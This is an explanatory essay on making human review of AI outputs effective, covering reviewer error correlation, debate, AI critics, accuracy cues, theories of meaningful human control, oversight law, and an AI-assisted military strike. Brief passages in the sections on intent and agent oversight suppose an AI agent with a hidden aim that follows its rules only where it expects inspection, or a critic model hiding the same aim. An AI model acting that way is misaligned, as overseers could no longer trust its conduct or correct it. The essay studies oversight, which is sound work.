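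Accuracy can matter more than independence when choosing a second reviewer. In this example, 9.8% of faults get past both reviewers when their correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, but halving the second reviewer's miss rate reduces it to 6.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 language models, whose judgements they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

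### Why second opinions repeat the same mistake

Suppose two managers approve an AI agent's purchase, both relying on its statement that it compared every price with the supplier's website. If the statement is false, both will miss the same wrong price, however experienced they are. Their judgements would be more independent if one of them checked the prices on the website without reading the agent's account.

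A model that checks its own work has a similar problem, because if training has consistently taught it an error, every answer it produces will repeat that error (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, 2026). Models from different companies also share errors, partly because developers train them on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation arises because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

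Adding models therefore helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes. By the usual formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. For nine models, this equals two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, it would never exceed about 2.3, however many models were added.

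People can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that accept both claims must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, someone who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish them from two models that are right. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

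### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to keep a reviewer's judgment independent is to withhold the AI system's answer until they have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with designs that made people wait for the answer or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

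Reviewers need to use advice when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as appropriate reliance. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), designs like Buçinca's reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, perhaps because people become more suspicious of all answers, good or bad. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that withhold a direct answer. People rely less on these chatbots when the chatbots are wrong, but they often take longer and don't reliably get better at deciding when to rely on them.

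Physicians in the heart-sounds trial also lost accuracy despite judging first, but only when they revised their first answers. An organisation could therefore keep the first answer and look more closely whenever it differs from the AI system's.

That would take a lot of extra work. In the earlier example of a physician who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 96% of the time, the two disagree on about 22 of every 100 yes-or-no cases. Those cases include about three of the system's four errors, but the physician is wrong in the other 19, so someone else has to examine all 22.

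A compulsory approval step does not ensure that reviewers check the output. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a literature review tool that requires the researcher to confirm each main stage before it continues. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking. The survey did not measure how many participants skipped the checks.

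### Explanations that people can check

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it is easier to check than the answer. If an AI system recommends reducing a dose "because the patient's kidney function has halved", a doctor can look that up. A reason such as "in view of the overall clinical picture" may sound just as sensible but includes no specific fact to check. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely make a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone, because they don't help people verify the answer.

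Explanations that people can't check may persuade them without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by a language model appeared to make people rely more on AI predictions but not decide more accurately. *PaperTrail* describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could verify, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

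*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked participants to decide whether to accept a model's verdict, giving them explanations and two evidence passages they could open with a click. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this set-up, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. But in the Microsoft interface studies, links to the evidence did not change how often people caught errors, and they made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

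A merely persuasive explanation can still raise accuracy, which makes experiments easy to misread. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer changes any answer that looks wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 6% |
| System's errors that remain | 8 | 12 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 12 | 5 |
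| Final accuracy | 80% | 83% |

The reviewer's d', which measures how well they tell wrong answers from right ones, is about 1.3 in both columns. The explanations have only made the reviewer more willing to accept the system's answers. Accuracy rises because the system is usually right, but the reviewer misses 50% more errors than before. If each missed error could injure a patient, the explanations have made the review worse.

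### Accuracy cues

A cue about how likely an answer is to be wrong shows the reviewer where to spend time. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial had physicians work with a faulty chatbot, tested such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In this trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

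One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of the outputs of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

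This is good evidence that the package helped, but it doesn't show which part helped. The score averages over faulty and sound cases. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But because half of the recommendations were faulty, a cue that only made physicians more suspicious could also have raised the average. In a clinic where faults are rare, that suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

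The case rating is a second opinion from AI, so it can help only when the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Models may detect errors that researchers have planted more easily than errors that models tend to make. If all four models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has less reason to examine it. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens.

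### AI critics

An AI critic points out a specific flaw instead of only giving a rating. The reviewer then has to check whether the flaw is real, which is often easier than finding it unaided. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critiques.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested language models as critics of computer code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human reviewers contributed mainly by reducing false alarms.

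Language models still raise false alarms when they review code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, and linked this bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. A programmer who gets many false warnings may start dismissing all warnings. A critic that reports no problems can also do harm if the reviewer takes that as a reason not to check.

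### Debate

Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They hoped each debater would expose the other's false claims so that the judge wouldn't have to find them. Early results with human judges were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In a study by Michael and colleagues (2023), the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser.

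*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.

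Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a comparison group, where a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but left people only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debate, which is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also started lower, which gave it more room to improve. Its final lead of about 9 points over the comparison group could be due to chance.

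Voting helped more than discussion. The researchers afterwards combined individual answers from two of the experiments into group votes, weighted by confidence. The accuracy of these votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In one of the two experiments, groups also discussed the question after reading the debate, but this barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion can pull people towards the majority, whereas a vote preserves independent judgements. The same pull appeared in panels of AI judges that were copies of one model, where a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

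People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. After reading a debate, people judged correctly 61.3% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could accept confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, although it would still accept many wrong ones.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared several oversight methods in games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

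In Carro's experiments, one of the two statements was always true and one debater always argued for it, but in ordinary review, both proposed answers may be wrong. If the debaters share a mistaken belief, neither has a reason to challenge it.

### The best case on each side

A simpler aid presents the best case for each answer without any exchange between the two sides. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested this on fact-checking. Some participants read one explanation supporting the model's verdict. Others read two, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

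When the single explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides were significantly more accurate. When it was right, seeing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because people had to choose between two arguments that could both sound convincing. Either way, showing people both sides did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them relevant passages to read.

Whether showing reviewers both sides is worthwhile depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Even if it raised their accuracy by 50 points when the system was wrong, a 14-point loss when the system was right would cancel the benefit unless the system erred in more than about 22% of cases. The aid makes more sense for unreliable systems, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

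### When an override helps

All of these aids leave the reviewer to decide whether to replace the system's answer. The effect of those decisions on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (reviewer's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on those cases)

To improve accuracy, a reviewer has to be right more often than the system on the cases they override, but not across all cases. For example, a physician who is worse than an AI system at diagnosis overall may reliably notice when it has mixed up two patients' records, and overriding it only in those cases raises accuracy. A physician who is better overall can still do harm by overriding the system when it is right.

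Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people used an AI system to help spot fake hotel reviews, they got four fewer right per 100 than the system did alone, because they overruled more of its right answers than its wrong ones. When the task was identifying birds, people and the system together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

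Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first. Both report effect sizes as Hedges' g:

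| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system (+0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when it was better (−0.54).

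The 2026 figures come from 1,955 results in 420 papers, but the comparison in the second row can use only the 171 results that included the AI system working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern is less likely to be seriously wrong because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people carried out.

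The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, whereas the 2026 analysis found that people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI system gave explanations. The larger gains don't show that explanations helped people find errors, because explanations that only made people more willing to accept the system's answers would also increase gains whenever the system outperformed the person.

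Dividing the work between a person and the AI system may be more promising than having the person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the system handled different parts of a task. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### What a less accurate physician can add

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO poses a challenge for human review. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* in October, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

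If such a physician overrides the system on 30 of 100 hard cases, with no sense of which ones it gets wrong, accuracy on those 30 falls from 83% to 36%, and overall accuracy falls from 83% to about 69%.

Suppose the physician has some sense of when a diagnosis looks wrong, and flags half of the system's 17 errors and 5% of its 83 right answers. If the physician replaces the roughly 13 flagged diagnoses with their own and is right 36% of the time, they correct about three errors and introduce nearly three new ones, so accuracy barely improves. If they instead refer those cases to a specialist who is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises to about 89%. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can therefore still be useful if they can tell which cases to refer to someone more likely to know it.

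The reviewer has to add something the system doesn't already have, and the diagnostic system MAI-DxO already has its own critic. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on MAI-DxO, explains that a single language model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. In one case, GPT-5 by itself suggested a nerve disorder and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth to a stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, and diagnosed scurvy. One case can't show how much the critic contributes, and IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models.

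A physician in a clinic may also know things that the system doesn't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends asking which partner has relevant information that the other lacks. In Microsoft's test, the physicians and the AI system both gathered information by asking questions and ordering tests in a simulation. At the bedside, a physician might notice that a patient can't stand without help, or hear from a relative that the patient has stopped taking their tablets.

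The gap between 83% and 36% probably also exaggerates the system's lead over the doctors who would normally handle these cases. IT之家 notes that specialists usually treat them and that the study included none. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. That study could record which diagnoses physicians override and whether the physician or the system turns out to be right, which the override condition requires.

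### Remedies for checking intent and aims

The trials described here of judging first, explanations, accuracy cues, critics, debate and two-sided arguments all tested correctness. Participants diagnosed illnesses, checked facts or looked for flaws, and researchers scored most of them against known answers. An aid that helps with these tasks may not help a reviewer decide whether an output is what somebody wanted.

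*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, comes closer to testing fit to intent. Each participant received one answer that respected their constraints and two that each broke one of them. But constraints that have been put into words are already part of a specification, so the study doesn't test whether people notice when an answer conflicts with wishes they never stated.

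The case for judging first is stronger when checking intent than when checking correctness, because an agent can change what a person wants. Researchers could test whether judging first helps by repeating the farming trial and asking half of the analysts to write down their preferred measure, with reasons, before the agent speaks. If judging first protects their intent, these analysts should end up agreeing with the agent much less often than those in the original trial did. Other analysts could see the best case for both options. This approach suits the farming task better than it suits fact-checking, because both options are defensible.

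None of these trials asked reviewers to judge an AI system's aim. An accuracy cue for aims would need systems whose aims are already known, such as the models with planted aims that researchers use in audits. Critic models would be easier to try, since they could point to suspicious steps in an action trace for a person to examine. But if the critic is a copy of the system under review, it may have the same aim and the same reason to hide it.

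## What makes human oversight meaningful

A reviewer with a good second opinion and accurate warnings still can't prevent errors if nobody acts on their objections. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers who have written about oversight mostly agree that a reviewer needs knowledge and power before an organisation can claim that a human is in charge. They disagree about whether to judge the reviewer, the AI system, or the institution that put the two together. The main laws require a person to take part, and increasingly a qualified person, but they don't require evidence that this person catches errors.

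### Responding to human reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start by observing that a person can take part in a process without controlling it, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

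Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. One example is a military system that reports to an officer whether children are present at a target. It has to report children if and only if they are there, and the operation has to change when the officer's reasons change.

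This resembles a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate, but it also covers situations that have not occurred yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing means that someone can follow the outcome back to at least one person who understood the system and was in a position to take responsibility for it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this person, a designer or user of the system, needs both a moral and a technical understanding of what it can do. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because they earlier chose to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before take-off that their cockpit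 will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead.

The account does not specify whose reasons the system should track. They may be a legislator's or a designer's instead of the operator's, so two people can accept the definition and disagree about whether a particular system meets it. A system can also be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves point out.

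### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the reviewer instead. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective only with all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
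- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. An effective reviewer is thus a morally responsible person who also intends to do the job well. An organisation that deprives a reviewer of information or power therefore cannot fairly blame them for the result. People seem to notice when these conditions are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a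 weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

A reviewer's other duties can undermine the intentions that oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the AI system's shortlist. If the only way to correct an unfair list is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager's two duties conflict.

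In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They break Sterz's conditions down into practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the reviewer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the reviewer is able to act and whether any available action would work in time. They also distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person finds errors. At the most demanding, the person and the system together do better than either alone, which human-AI combinations on average have not achieved.

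Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend which patients can go home, and a nurse can stop any discharge. Sterz and colleagues would ask whether the nurse has the power, knowledge, alertness and will to stop a dangerous one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the recommendation changes if a frail patient lives alone. If it doesn't, and the nurse never learns this about the patient, the arrangement fails to track a reason that matters. Gaube and colleagues would count the patients harmed, including any who catch an infection because an overcautious nurse kept them in.

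Counting harm is the best test where possible, because a reviewer who seems to meet every condition may still miss faults. But if serious harm is too rare to count, or appears only years later, the hospital has to rely on the conditions as indirect evidence.

### Agents that act too often to check

All of these accounts become harder to apply when an AI agent takes many small actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that answers email and arranges meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and each takes a minute to check, the researcher spends 40 minutes an hour checking and might as well do without the agent. Looking only at monthly totals would save time but wouldn't reveal whether the agent had told a journalist about unpublished results.

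Baum and colleagues recommend moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent's work. The researcher first writes rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, such as when it receives a message from a journalist. Afterwards, the researcher inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the instructions.

They connect this to tracking by distinguishing near reasons from distant ones. A near reason might be the wish to send a particular reply now, while distant reasons are broader plans and commitments, such as keeping collaborators' trust. An agent may respond perfectly to near reasons and still miss the distant ones. A human assistant learns the distant reasons through training and conversation, but nobody can count on an AI agent to do the same, so the researcher has to write them down.

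This makes oversight of agents more practical, but it brings back the problem of writing a complete specification, because researchers can't write down wishes they haven't thought of. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the principal states the rules, when someone translates them into a form the agent can use, when the agent has to follow them, or when the principal inspects the results. A failure to follow the rules is the most worrying, because an agent with a bad aim might follow them only where it expected an inspection.

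### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green thinks that governments have asked too much of reviewers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

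1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will correct the errors.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore leave the risk in place, while making the algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
4. They also shift blame to frontline staff, although the people who chose and designed the system had more control over the harm.
5. So the burden should move to institutions, which should have to justify an algorithm before they use it.

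Green bases the claim that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them partly on research on automation bias and partly on cases from policing and the courts. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct at three times the actual rate. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many introduced a bias of their own by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

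Green's example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not answer the worry that the score is wrong.

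A case from Detroit shows how blame can shift to the people who use an AI system. Police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate.

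Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy, while a trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide by itself when little discretion is needed. For cases between these two, the agency would have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that they can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

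### Replies to Green

The premise that people cannot oversee algorithms is the easiest to dispute, because some evidence contradicts it. Green acknowledges that staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, and people helped by an AI system classified birds better than the people or the system did alone. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and warn against dismissing human oversight before it is clear what makes it effective.

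Green's premise is too strong as a general claim, but a weaker premise supports the same conclusion. If reviewers do well at some tasks and badly at others, an agency can't know in advance which kind of task it has, and Green found no policy requiring it to find out before launch. The good results from Allegheny County therefore justify testing reviewers rather than assuming they will succeed.

Another reply is that a reviewer matters even if they catch few errors, because somebody has to answer for the decision. A person refused a benefit may want an official who can explain the refusal and apologise if it was wrong. Relational accounts build on this idea by treating responsibility as something one person owes another. Baum and colleagues offer such an account for AI agents, arguing that the principal must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because the principal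 had an earlier chance to take precautions.

This is a good reason to have an answerable person, but it does not establish that the reviewer should be that person. On Baum's account, the answerable person is whoever set the agent's rules and could have set better ones. In Detroit, that would be the police leadership more than the officer who acted on the match, which is close to Green's view.

A third reply relies on contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision. They often know things the reviewer doesn't. A patient can say that a record belongs to someone else, and a driver can explain an odd route. Whoever reviews the challenge also has a specific error to look for, which is easier than searching for an unknown one.

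Green objects that a right to challenge decisions puts the work on people who have already been harmed and may lack the time or knowledge to use it. Cigna's Medicare Advantage members, for example, appealed only about one in five refusals. The right to challenge works best as an addition to review beforehand, because it can't help people whom the decision has killed or who never learn of it.

Green's remedy has weaknesses too. An agency that wants to buy an algorithm would write its own justification, and a busy council could approve it as casually as a tired reviewer approves a command. Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform in practice, because people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. Green calls for continued monitoring after launch, but this helps only if the agency measures missed faults and is willing to withdraw the system.

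Some objections to an algorithm would remain even if its reviewers were perfect. Critics of police facial recognition, for instance, object to the surveillance itself, which becomes more effective if people correct the system's errors. Green worries that better review would make such systems harder to oppose.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but the person can usually still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by adding a clerk who signs everything. European regulators responded with guidance that the human's part must be "meaningful, rather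 than just a token gesture".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing companies, in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said specialist staff had reviewed the cases and two of them had to agree, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court considered the human role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. The court also found that Ola made automated decisions when it gave drivers a fraud score and a profile that affected which rides they received.

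Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank clerk formally decides on the loan.

In these rulings, the courts considered more than whether a person had signed off, but they still judged the review process rather than its results. The Amsterdam court didn't ask what share of wrongful deactivations Uber's staff had stopped. Regulators' guidance comes slightly closer to results by treating very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But an approval rate alone doesn't show whether anyone examined the cases.

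California's privacy regulations on automated decisions define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, must analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business counts as having replaced human decision-making with the technology. The definition does not cover the reviewer's motive. It also sets no minimum review time, though a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds could not plausibly claim to have analysed them.

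Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further in principle. High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little in the article about intentions. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who understands a risk score perfectly can still accept a wrong one if the software used another person's file.

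The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Providers must design high-risk systems so that reviewers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since physicians who had taken a course in evaluating AI answers still followed wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd to single out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases matter too.

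For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, even though a false match can do the most damage there. A second person adds little if both look at the same blurred image and make the same mistake. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a related danger, that each could leave the job to the other.

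For systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Rule | What it tests | Does it test results? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part | No |
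| Article 22, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Whether that person had the knowledge and influence to matter | No |
| California's definition | Whether the reviewer can interpret, analyse and change the decision | No |
| AI Act, general duty in Article 14 | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Partly: the aim is less harm, but there is no minimum catch rate |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Whether two qualified people each confirmed the match | No |
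| Green's proposal, which is not law | Whether experiments show that people can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it | Yes, before use |

Legislators have a practical reason to test the process, because a court can establish whether a reviewer had authority, whereas measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes many cases with known answers. But Article 14 already makes effectiveness the standard, so courts and standards bodies will have to decide what counts as evidence of it. Wherever a provider or user claims that human review makes a system safe, they could ask for data on how many planted faults the reviewers caught.

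### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, where a wrong approval can be fatal within minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that analyses data from satellites, drones, sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets.

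The number of targets alone does not show that careful review was impossible. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. That figure is not an estimate of actual review time, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have examined some of them long before the war. Spending 30 minutes on each target would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift, and a large military can find that many analysts. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is in practice "exceedingly small", but he gave no figures.

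One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven, according to a summary on a French technology site, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. The site's headline overstates the finding by blaming Palantir's AI for the strike, since the summary lists Maven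 as one of several contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It had not released the findings by 26 November, so any account of who saw what, and for how long, is provisional.

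In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would establish only that a person was present. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, meaningful oversight depends on whether the strike would have gone ahead if the planners' information had correctly shown a school full of children. If the press reports are accurate, that information was out of date, so the operation could not respond to the most important fact, the presence of the children.

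More time alone would not have solved that problem. An analyst with a whole day and the same old images might still have approved the target. A source that did not depend on Maven's data, such as a recent photograph or a current list of schools, could have helped. O'Connor also mentions reports of ignored warnings. If somebody had the right information but could not stop the strike, a lack of authority contributed to the failure, as well as a lack of knowledge.

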